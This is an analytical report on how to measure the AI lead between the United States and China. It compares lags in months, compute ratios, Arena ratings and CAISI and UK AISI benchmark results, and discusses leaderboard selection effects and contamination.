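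The main objection to measuring a lead in months is that a month contains more progress when progress is faster. Progress has already sped up once. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has gained 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. Models without that ability had gained 6 points a year. A seven-month lag was therefore worth about 3.5 points at the old rate and is worth about 8 now. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change earlier, to April 2024, and gives a smaller increase of 90%, which still nearly doubles the rate.

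The Chinese lag shows how misleading this can be. It was longest in May 2024, when GPT-4 had been out for 14 months and no Chinese model had matched it. On Epoch's September scores, the best Chinese model was then 10.6 points behind the American frontier. By the day before Kimi K3's release, the lag had fallen to 7.1 months and the gap to 8.9 points, so China had halved the American lead in months but closed about a sixth of it in points.

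The distortion could be much larger once AI speeds up research, as with OpenBrain's two-month lead in *AI 2027*. A writer can guard against it by stating how fast the frontier is moving as well as the lag, so that readers can work out the gap. How much the objection matters for a pause depends on what the leader wants the time for. If AI speeds up safety research as much as everything else, more safety work will also get done in two months. Auditors, courts and parliaments are unlikely to speed up as much, so they would probably get little more done in two months than they do now.

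## How is a lead expressed as a ratio of compute?

A compute ratio compares what developers put into their models, so outsiders can estimate it from chip sales and power use before the models come out. But writers use "compute lead" for four different quantities: the chips a company or country owns, the chips one lab uses, the compute in that lab's largest training run, and effective compute, which also accounts for better algorithms.

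### From chips to effective compute

The chips a company owns are the easiest to count. Because some chips are much faster than others, analysts convert them all into H100-equivalents, named after an NVIDIA chip from 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure. By this measure, one of Google's newer chips counts as 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total.

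Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, can't use all of these. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the other half with services such as video recommendations and ad selection. OpenAI rents nearly all the compute it uses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's total at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Google therefore owned about three times as much compute as OpenAI used, but Epoch can't tell whether DeepMind or OpenAI had more available.

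The compute in a training run depends on how many chips a developer uses, how fast they are, how much of their capacity does useful work and how long the run lasts. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the supplement to *AI 2027* on computing power, gives the example of 100,000 H100s running for four months. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and at 30% of that speed the run comes to about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A follower with 50,000 H100s could do the same run in eight months.

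A follower might not need to wait that long to match the leader's largest run, because a laboratory's largest run takes only part of its compute. In 2024 OpenAI used most of its compute for research, and the rest for training and running its public models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A follower with half as many chips could match the leader's largest run in the same time by doing less research, though this would slow its later progress.

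Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms since a base year. If algorithms have become nine times as efficient since 2023, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute, because a developer using 2023 algorithms would have needed that much to train an equally capable model.

DeepSeek's R1 shows why the adjustment matters, because it outscored GPT-4 with about a fifth of the training compute. Relative to GPT-4, R1's effective compute was more than five times its actual compute. If Epoch's compute estimates for the two models are right, efficiency rose by a factor of at least 2.4 a year in the 22 months between them.

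### Converting months into a ratio

If the follower's best model is as capable as the leader's was eight months ago, the two models have the same effective compute. The leader is therefore ahead by however much its own effective compute has grown in those eight months:

Ratio = (yearly growth factor)^(lag in months / 12)

The yearly growth factor is the growth in training compute multiplied by the growth in algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows by a factor of four to five a year, though it has little data on closed models after early 2025. A common estimate for algorithmic efficiency is a factor of three a year. If compute grows fivefold and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A lag of 4 months then equals a ratio of about 2.5, a lag of 8 months a ratio of about 6, and Anthropic's 12 to 24 months a ratio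 of 15 to 225.

The formula also works backwards:

Lag in months = 12 × log(ratio) / log(yearly growth factor)

An 11-fold lead in effective compute, for example, equals a lag of about 10.6 months.

The second formula gives the forward-looking lag when the follower's growth factor replaces the leader's. A follower that has one-sixth of the leader's effective compute and grows it 15-fold a year needs eight months to reach the leader's present level. If the follower's training compute grows only threefold a year, its effective compute grows ninefold and it needs about ten months.

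Two followers can trail the leader by the same ratio of effective compute but have different numbers of chips. A follower that does what the leader did eight months ago has 2.9 times less training compute and half the algorithmic efficiency, so its effective compute is about six times lower. Another follower could be just as far behind with algorithms as good as the leader's and a sixth of the training compute. If both got as many chips as the leader, only the second would catch up at once.

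Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised this kind of accounting in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He counted in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and estimated that training compute and algorithms each added about half an order of magnitude a year. Together they give tenfold growth a year, so an eight-month lag is a ratio of 4.6. Orders of magnitude can be added, which makes the arithmetic easier. A developer that is one order ahead in compute and half an order ahead in algorithms has a combined lead of one and a half orders, or about 32 times.

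### How much depends on the estimate for algorithms

The figure of three times a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues studied language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Their uncertainty range was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to gains of 5.3 to 1.8 times a year. The table keeps training compute growing fivefold a year and varies only the estimate for algorithms.

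| Algorithmic gain per year | 4-month lag | 8-month lag | 12-month lag | 24-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 2.1 | 4.3 | 9 | about 80 |
| 3 times | 2.5 | 6.1 | 15 | 225 |
| 5.3 times | 3.0 | 8.9 | 26 | about 700 |

The choice of estimate hardly matters for a lag of a few months, but it changes the ratio by a factor of almost nine for Anthropic's 24 months, so a writer who turns a two-year lead into a compute ratio should give a range. Ho and colleagues published new estimates in December 2025, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, this time using capability scores that combine many benchmarks. These were higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them, which suggests that three times a year is somewhat low.

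The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, estimates that the compute needed to reach a capability that someone else has already reached falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. These figures are far higher than three, but they apply to followers. The formula needs the leader's rate of progress, and a leader has nobody ahead of it to copy. Using MIRI's figures in place of three would mistakenly turn an eight-month lag into a ratio of about 19 to 45.

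The MIRI figures are more useful for estimating how long a follower with less compute will take to match the leader's current model. Suppose a follower has one-eleventh of the leader's training compute and this amount doesn't grow. It can train an equally good model once the compute needed has fallen 11-fold. That takes 26 months if the requirement falls threefold a year, ten months if it falls 16-fold and seven months if it falls 60-fold. Estimates of how long a large advantage in chips can hold a follower back therefore depend on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress.

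Growth in training compute will probably change too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's tripled, they would use about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as chip production. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that growth in the world's AI compute, measured by power capacity, will slow from about 2.2 times a year now to 1.25 times a year by 2031.

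If growth in training compute slowed to the same 1.25 times a year and algorithms still improved threefold a year, effective compute would grow by only 3.75 times a year. An 11-fold lead would then equal about 22 months, twice as long as at today's pace. A scenario set in 2031 therefore shouldn't use the 2025 growth rate to convert a compute ratio into months.

### *AI 2027*'s compute forecast

Dean begins with the world's supply of chips. He expects chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year, in line with the past trend, and factories to make 1.65 times as many. Together, these multiply computing power by about 2.25 a year. The tightest limits on production are advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and the supply of fast memory. Dean expects capacity in both to double each year, but he divides that growth by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. On these assumptions,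 the world's stock grows from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027.

He then estimates that the share of the stock used by the leading company grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year, from around 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027, as revenue from AI lets the leading companies outbid everyone else for chips. Since the stock itself grows by a factor of 2.25 a year, the leader's compute grows by a factor of 3.4 a year, or about 40-fold over the three years.

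Finally, Dean divides the leader's compute among its uses. Training runs take 40% until 2027 and then fall to 20%, while research experiments grow from 4% to 35%. He calls this split a best guess and considers it less well informed than his forecasts of supply and shares. The table shows the resulting training runs.

| Model | Training period | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 to May 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP |
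| Agent-1 | July 2025 to February 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Agent-2 | April 2026 to March 2027 | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Agent-3 | March to August 2027 | adds 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Agent-4 | August to December 2027 | adds 10²⁸ FLOP |

Training compute grows 20-fold from Agent-0 to Agent-2 in 22 months, or about fivefold a year. This is faster than the leader's total compute grows, partly because Agent-2 trains for twelve months instead of eight. After that, the leader mostly continues training the model it already has. In late 2027, a rival could match the size of the leader's largest training run and still have far less compute for experiments, where the leader is putting most of its new chips.

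Dean expects China's share of the world's compute to stay at about 12 to 14%. But he also expects China to pool its compute, raising the part it devotes to building advanced AI from 2 or 3% of the world's total to 12%. At the end of 2027, the leading American company would have 20%, less than twice as much as the Chinese project. In a scenario where one side merges its laboratories, the ratio between the two countries' compute is therefore a poor guide to the ratio between their leading projects.

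Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were probably running in data centres. Dean had forecast 18 million. OpenAI had 1.7 million, or 10 to 15% of the operational stock, compared with the 9% that Dean gave the leading company for a period around the same date.

Compute also grew faster than Dean forecast. OpenAI's quadrupled in 2025 and the world's roughly tripled, while he had expected factors of 3.4 and 2.25. The world's growth beat his forecast partly because he assumed a starting stock of 8.5 million, and a stock that tripled to 20 million must have started the year at just under 7 million. OpenAI's share of the world's stock rose by a factor of about 1.3, a little less than the 1.5 he expected, so OpenAI's extra growth came from the unexpectedly fast growth in the world's supply.

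The ratios between American laboratories were much smaller than those between countries. Epoch estimates that Anthropic had at least 1 million H100-equivalents and xAI 600,000 to 700,000, which puts OpenAI ahead of Anthropic by at most 1.7 to 1. If that were a ratio of effective compute, it would equal a lead of a little over two months. These figures exclude the chips that cloud companies use to sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which Epoch thinks would add roughly 25% to each company's total.

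### From 3 to 1 up to 49 to 1

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned more than 70%, a ratio of roughly 14 to 1. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and the foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Epoch thinks smuggling may be significant but is unlikely to add the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap.

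The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* has a much lower ratio of 5 to 1. It puts China's share of the world's compute at about 15% and the share of all countries other than the United States and China at about 10%, which leaves 75% for the United States. Counting rented chips explains part of the difference. Dean credits China with half of the compute in his "rest of the world" category because so much of it is in Malaysia and Singapore, where he thinks Chinese companies are the likely users.

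The ratio also depends on the unit. Europe 2031 puts China's share of the world's AI compute at about 11.5% when measured by the electricity its chips can draw, but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips do less work per watt. Counting chips without weighting them by speed shrinks the American advantage further. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimates that there were 14.3 million American AI chips and 4.6 million Chinese ones at the end of 2025, or about 3 to 1, but notes that the gap in computing power is larger.

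Other analysts compare a single year's production. Anthropic's figure of 4% for Huawei's output relative to NVIDIA's matches the one in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. McGuire deliberately assumed high Huawei production of 2 million chips in 2026, compared with 6.75 million from NVIDIA, whose chips are more powerful. His middle estimate puts Huawei below 3%. The 4% figure, a ratio of 25 to 1, is therefore his cautious estimate of NVIDIA's lead. But it compares only the two companies' new chips and leaves out the NVIDIA chips that Chinese developers bought in earlier years and still use.

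*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compares the total AI compute produced for the United States and for China in 2026. The institute estimates that the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much as China if it exports no AI chips there and nobody smuggles any. The range is wide because NVIDIA's newest chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which is faster but less precise, and analysts disagree about how much developers benefit from this. With unlimited sales of NVIDIA's older H200 chip to China, the institute expects the ratio to fall below 7 to 1.

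Anthropic's own headline ratio, 11 to 1, is harder to check because Anthropic attributes it to "one study" without naming it. Anthropic presents the ratio as the result of stronger American restrictions, yet AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026), a commentary published a month earlier, estimates that it was already between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. If both figures measure the same thing, stronger restrictions would roughly preserve the present ratio, and 11 to 1 is weak support for a lead that grows to 12 to 24 months. If they measure different things, readers can't interpret Anthropic's ratio without knowing what the study counted.

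The AI Frontiers range is uncertain because nobody outside China knows how many chips the country has. Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 alone range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips. The commentary mentions a proposal by Congressman John Moolenaar to allow chip exports only while the American advantage is at least 10 to 1. Under such a rule, a 20% error in the estimate could decide whether sales go ahead.

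The table treats each ratio as a ratio of effective compute and converts it into months with the 15-fold growth factor. None of them is actually a ratio of effective compute, so the last column shows only how large an error a writer can make by choosing the wrong ratio.

| What the ratio compares | United States to China | Source | Months, if taken as effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of AI chips | 3 to 1 | CSIS | 5 |
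| Share of the world's AI compute | 5 to 1 | AI Futures Project | 7 |
| Stock of chips, weighted by performance | 9 to 12 to 1 | AI Frontiers | 10 to 11 |
| Compute owned by five American companies and by all Chinese ones | 14 to 1 | Epoch AI | 12 |
| NVIDIA's and Huawei's output in 2026 | 25 to 1 | McGuire | 14 |
| All compute produced in 2026, without exports or smuggling | 21 to 49 to 1 | IFP | 13 to 17 |

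A writer could cite a published compute ratio to support a lead of either five or seventeen months. To measure the lead better, the writer would have to estimate how good the algorithms of each side's leading laboratory are and how much compute it puts into its best model. Outsiders know much less about both than about chip sales.

### Can one multiplier fit both sides?

The conversion assumes that a better algorithm multiplies everyone's compute by the same factor. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) gives a reason to doubt this. Ho's earlier work implied that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Innovations they knew only from other papers added less than another factor of ten.

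They found much of the missing gain by comparing two language model designs at several sizes. The transformer, the design today's models use, beats the older LSTM by a margin that grows with training compute. By extrapolating to large models, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers.

If other algorithms behave this way, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute gains less from the same method, even if the leader publishes every detail. Multiplying both sides' compute by the same factor would then understate the lead. It would also be unclear which estimate of algorithmic progress to use, because estimates from small models would be much lower than estimates from frontier models.

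The objection applies less to today's rivals, whose models are much closer to each other than the models of 2012 are to those of 2023. Leading American and Chinese developers already use transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues found that many of the other innovations they tested depend little on scale. If, for illustration, the benefit of better algorithms rose by about a quarter for every tenfold increase in compute, an 11-fold lead in training compute would become a 14-fold lead in effective compute. At the 15-fold growth factor, this would add about one month to the lag, far less than the uncertainty from chip counts.

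The reply doesn't cover the case where the leader discovers something as important as the transformer. If the new method helps only in training runs larger than the follower has the chips for, the follower won't gain much from the method being published or stolen until it gets more chips. A scenario with such a breakthrough should therefore specify how large a training run the method needs and when the follower would have enough chips for one.

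## What do benchmark and leaderboard gaps show about who leads?

Unlike compute ratios, test scores measure the finished models. Evaluators can publish scores within days of a release, so most public claims about who is ahead rely on them. But a point means something different on each scale. A 40-point gap is small on the voting site Arena but would be huge on the Artificial Analysis index, where the best model in June 2026 scored 60.

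### Single tests and their ceilings

The simplest score is the share of a benchmark's tasks that a model solves. A model may answer the same question differently each time, so Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and reports the average score with a margin of error. Epoch finds that other testers often don't report the prompt and settings they used, which makes it hard to tell why two testers' scores for the same model differ.

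A benchmark is saturated when most strong models get nearly everything right, so it is no longer useful for comparing them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports saturation on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge with over 12,000 multiple-choice questions. In early 2026 the top 15 models all scored at least 87%, and just over four points separated first from fifteenth. A follower can score close to the leader on such a test and still be far behind on harder work.

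The same gap in percentage points also reflects a larger difference in the odds of a correct answer when scores are near 100% than when they are near 75%. When CAISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.5 led by six points on GPQA Diamond (96% to 90%) and by five on FrontierScience, another science test (79% to 74%). On GPQA Diamond, GPT-5.5 got 24 answers right for every one it got wrong, and DeepSeek's model got nine, so GPT-5.5's odds of answering correctly were 2.7 times as high as DeepSeek's. On FrontierScience, they were only 1.3 times as high.

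### What Arena's 39 points mean

On Arena, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then fits a rating to each model, much as chess federations rate players with the Elo system. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If model A has rating R_A and model B has R_B, then:

Chance that a voter prefers A = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

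Two models with equal ratings each win half the votes, and a model rated 400 points higher than another wins ten votes for every one it loses.

In March 2026, the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0, had 1,464. By the formula, the 39-point difference means voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

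Stanford HAI instead describes the gap as 2.7%, which is 39 divided by 1,464. This percentage is meaningless because Elo ratings have no natural zero. Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating, which would make the gap 1.6%, or subtract 1,000, which would make it 8.4%, without changing any predicted vote.

Fortune still reported that the American model led "by just 2.7%", and The Next Web (2026) compared that figure with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks in May 2023, as if both were in the same unit. Arena's own ratings allow a fairer comparison. In May 2023 GPT-4 was more than 300 points ahead of the best Chinese model, so voters would have preferred it at least about 85% of the time. The fall from 85% to 56% is large, but a reader of the press comparison would think that the American lead had almost vanished.

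Arena points are more informative when converted into months. The best American rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, the 39-point gap, which Stanford reports as 2.7%, is worth about five months. CAISI's estimate for the same spring is eight months, so the two are closer than they first appear.

Arena's ratings can still mislead, because people vote for the answer they like, and Stanford HAI warns that an answer's length and style can sway them. In February 2025 DeepSeek's R1 came within 5 Arena points of the top American model, or about three weeks at the same pace, but China was never less than four months behind on Epoch's index.

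The ratings are even weaker evidence of which American company leads. In March 2026 Anthropic was 8 points ahead of xAI, 9 ahead of Google and 22 ahead of OpenAI. An 8-point lead means winning 51% of the votes, and the margins of error overlap for many of the top models. Scenario writers therefore can't use Arena to measure the leading company's margin over its closest domestic rival.

### Choosing which model to enter

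A developer can also raise its Arena ranking by testing many versions of a model there and releasing the one that voters like best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million Arena votes on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that Arena let a few developers, most notably Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, test many versions privately. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in a single month before it released Llama 4.

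The developers who got the most exposure also got the most data about what voters ask and prefer. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena-style requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters models on Arena and had complained that the site was showing them too rarely.

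LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several of the claims and argues that any bias from picking the best version disappears quickly as new votes come in. LMArena, the company behind the site, promised that if a developer tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had 2,000 new votes. In another version of the response, the company promises to state explicitly that every developer may test several versions.

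They also disagree about the size of the effect. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical rebuttal, disputes a simulation in which testing 20 versions gains a developer about 100 points. The rebuttal's own simulation entered many identical models and produced an effect about a tenth as large. But when the models are identical, the developer can only pick the one with the luckiest score, and fresh votes correct for luck. If the versions differ in tone or layout, the developer can pick the one voters actually prefer, and fresh votes will confirm that preference even if the model is no better at anything else.

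In its first reply, Arena said it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that the reply didn't address developers choosing their best-scoring version. Arena's answer doesn't rule out that practice, because developers choose which model to release after seeing the scores.

All four developers that Singh and colleagues name are American, so the practice would tend to exaggerate the American lead. A 100-point effect would more than account for the 39-point gap, and a 10-point effect would account for about a quarter of it. But the study ends eleven months before Stanford's comparison, and Anthropic, whose model led by then, isn't one of the four. The practice is therefore a good reason to distrust small differences on Arena, but only weak evidence that the American lead in March 2026 was false.

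### Indices built from several tests

Artificial Analysis combines tests by taking a weighted average. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of its index, which has nine tests in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Each category counts for a quarter of the total. The largest single weights, 15% each, go to four tests:

- AA-Briefcase, in which models work through business projects with thousands of source files.
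- FrontierCode, in which they change code in open-source projects.
- Terminal-Bench-Science, in which they do scientific tasks by typing computer commands.
- AA-Omniscience, which rewards correct answers and penalises invented ones.

Some test scores must be converted before they can be averaged. AA-Briefcase, for example, produces an Elo rating from comparisons between models' work. The company subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between zero and one. After this conversion, a lead of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index.

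The weights reflect Artificial Analysis's judgement about which work matters, and the company changes them. In version 4.3, tests of agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, counted for 30% and coding for 20%. The company made the coding tasks harder in that version because older tests were saturating. It also raised the weight of tests with private tasks or answers from 40% to 45%, to make the index harder to game. Even small updates can change scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that scores rose slightly in August when it improved the AI models that grade the answers. A gap in index points therefore means little unless both scores come from the same known version.

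The size of the gap also depends on which models the comparison includes. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the best open-weight models scored 44 in June 2026. They trailed the best closed model by 16 points if Claude Fable 5 counts, and by 12 points if it doesn't. Fable 5 had the top score, but customers couldn't use it at the time.

A single total can also hide very uneven performance. Sebastian Raschka, who publishes profiles of models' scores, gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scores 26 overall but 40.6 in knowledge work and 13 in science.

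Item response theory, which estimates models' abilities and tasks' difficulties together, handles easy and hard tasks differently from a weighted average. CAISI uses the simplest version, which has one number for each model and one for each task. If a model's ability is θ and a task's difficulty is δ, the probability p that the model solves the task is:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

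A model succeeds at a task 50% of the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, 73% when its ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher.

A model's odds of success on a task, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If one model has higher ability than another, its odds are therefore higher by the same factor on every task. CAISI converts θ into points so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds. The models needn't all take the same tests, because the estimated difficulties put the tests on a common scale.

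The formula assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking doesn't fit that assumption, and its score will depend on how many tasks of each kind the evaluator includes. The ECI also uses item response theory, but with different tests and a different scale. Readers can compare a gap on the ECI with a gap on CAISI's scale only when both are in months.

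### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek's model on nine benchmarks in five fields, and it published the results in May. Two of the benchmarks, PortBench and a restricted set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, use tasks that aren't public, so developers are unlikely to have trained on them. The table includes GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model that CAISI used to compare costs.

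| Test | Field | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78% | 44% | 41% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 74% | 73% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 90% | 87% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% | No score |
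| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 97% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 96% | 93% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 96% | 92% |

On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,260, each with a margin of error of 28. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. It should succeed 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, and about 61% of the time on one that DeepSeek's model solves 10% of the time.

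Much of this gap was new. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, has 999 points, so DeepSeek's model trailed it by 199 points, or about three times the odds. GPT-5.5, released in April, more than doubled that deficit but didn't change the backward-looking lag of about eight months, which is measured from GPT-5's release.

CAISI also inferred a gap of about two months from DeepSeek's self-published results, in which V4 Pro was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then about two months old. DeepSeek's own technical paper puts the model about three to six months behind the frontier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* reports the same admission and adds that its writers think the gap feels larger.

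Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, trace the large gap on CAISI's scale to three of the nine tests and find a problem with each:

- On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges, CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on only some of the tasks and estimated the rest.
- PortBench is private, and CAISI built it.
- On ARC-AGI-2, CAISI calculated scores differently from the public leaderboard.

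They note that the gap between open and closed models on the ECI has mostly stayed between three and seven months since R1.

The three disputed tests carry half the weight of the nine in the table. This is because CAISI gives each field equal weight and divides it equally among the field's tests, and cyber and abstract reasoning have only one test each in the table. GPT-5.5's advantage is 33 to 39 percentage points on the three disputed tests and at most seven on the other six.

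CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, which answers the most damaging suspicion, that it picked tests because DeepSeek did badly on them. The ARC-AGI-2 objection is also fairly weak, since CAISI scored all the models in its table the same way. But committing in advance doesn't show that one hacking test deserves as much weight as three mathematics tests. Someone who cares mostly about science could choose other weights in advance and find a much smaller gap.

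CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which has an interest in which country leads. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear that "American AI dominates". That interest is a reason to compare CAISI's results with those of testers outside the American government, such as Epoch and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

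### Contamination and test conditions

Contamination happens when a model has seen test questions, or close copies of them, during training, so its score partly reflects memory. Stanford HAI reports that independent testers have found models doing worse than their developers claimed. Critics accused Meta of training Llama 4 on benchmark data, but Meta disputed this.

DeepSeek also trails by more on a private software test than on a public one, though contamination may not be the reason. Its V4 Pro was seven points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, whose tasks are public, and 34 points behind on PortBench, whose tasks are private. GPT-5.4 mini shows almost the same pattern, with 73% on the public test and 41% on the private one. Unless OpenAI's small model is contaminated too, the simpler explanation is that PortBench separates strong models from weaker ones better. The tasks also differ,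 since PortBench involves rewriting a whole program in another language and SWE-Bench Verified involves fixing a reported bug.

Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, assumes that Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American ones because they want to be seen as close behind, but he thinks it would be naive to believe that this alone explains their scores. He says open-weight models are far behind on a few unusual tests, including ARC-AGI-2, and unexpectedly strong on many others. He expects them to struggle more as American companies move into specialised work in accounting, law and healthcare, where evaluators have few good tests. If he is right, today's benchmarks understate the lead, because they cover the skills developers were working on a year ago.

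Test conditions can matter as much as the questions. In its July report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplied for the mathematics tests. Scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. Strong models scored within about five points of one another on those tests, so the prompt could decide their order.

Testers limit how long an agent may work, usually by capping its tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. CAISI allowed a million tokens per task on PortBench and half a million on SWE-Bench Verified, with each token a model wrote counting as one and each token it read counting as less. Equal limits make the comparison orderly, but Brand and Lambert object that developers train their models to work inside richer coding tools than CAISI's simple set-up, so the results can understate what models can do in practice. They cite Bun, a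 tool for running JavaScript, which has moved from one programming language to another with a million lines of changes, work that benchmark scores suggest is beyond current models. Better tools would presumably help both sides, so it is hard to say whether the gap would shrink or grow.

A limit in dollars would favour the cheaper model. In one of the British institute's tests, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the same money, DeepSeek's model could have used about 70 times as many tokens. The extra tokens could have helped it get further if it needed a longer run, but not if it was stuck.

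### How the gap differs between kinds of work

Followers have been closest in knowledge and mathematics and furthest behind in hacking and software. In September 2025, the best American model that CAISI tested solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best. Two months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, just below GPT-5's 89.8%, and was slightly ahead on one mathematics test. In CAISI's tests on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

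By the summer of 2026, the lag in cyber skills was shorter than the overall lag on CAISI's scale. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds that the model, released on 16 June, was similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and similar in cyber to Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

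The overall gap fell from eight months for DeepSeek's model to six for GLM-5.2, but the two reports don't use the same tests. CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests on which DeepSeek's model did worst, and added a hacking test called ExploitBench. GLM-5.2 may really have come closer to the frontier, or the new mix of tests may have been easier for it.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports similar lags from separate tests. The institute used two kinds of test:

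- **Narrow tasks:** 70 problems that each test a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. Every model had five attempts at each.
- **Cyber ranges:** simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish on its own. In one of them, "The Last Ones", the attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Model | Tester and type of test | Closest American model | Lag |
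|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, overall | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, "The Last Ones" | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
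| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, "The Last Ones" | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

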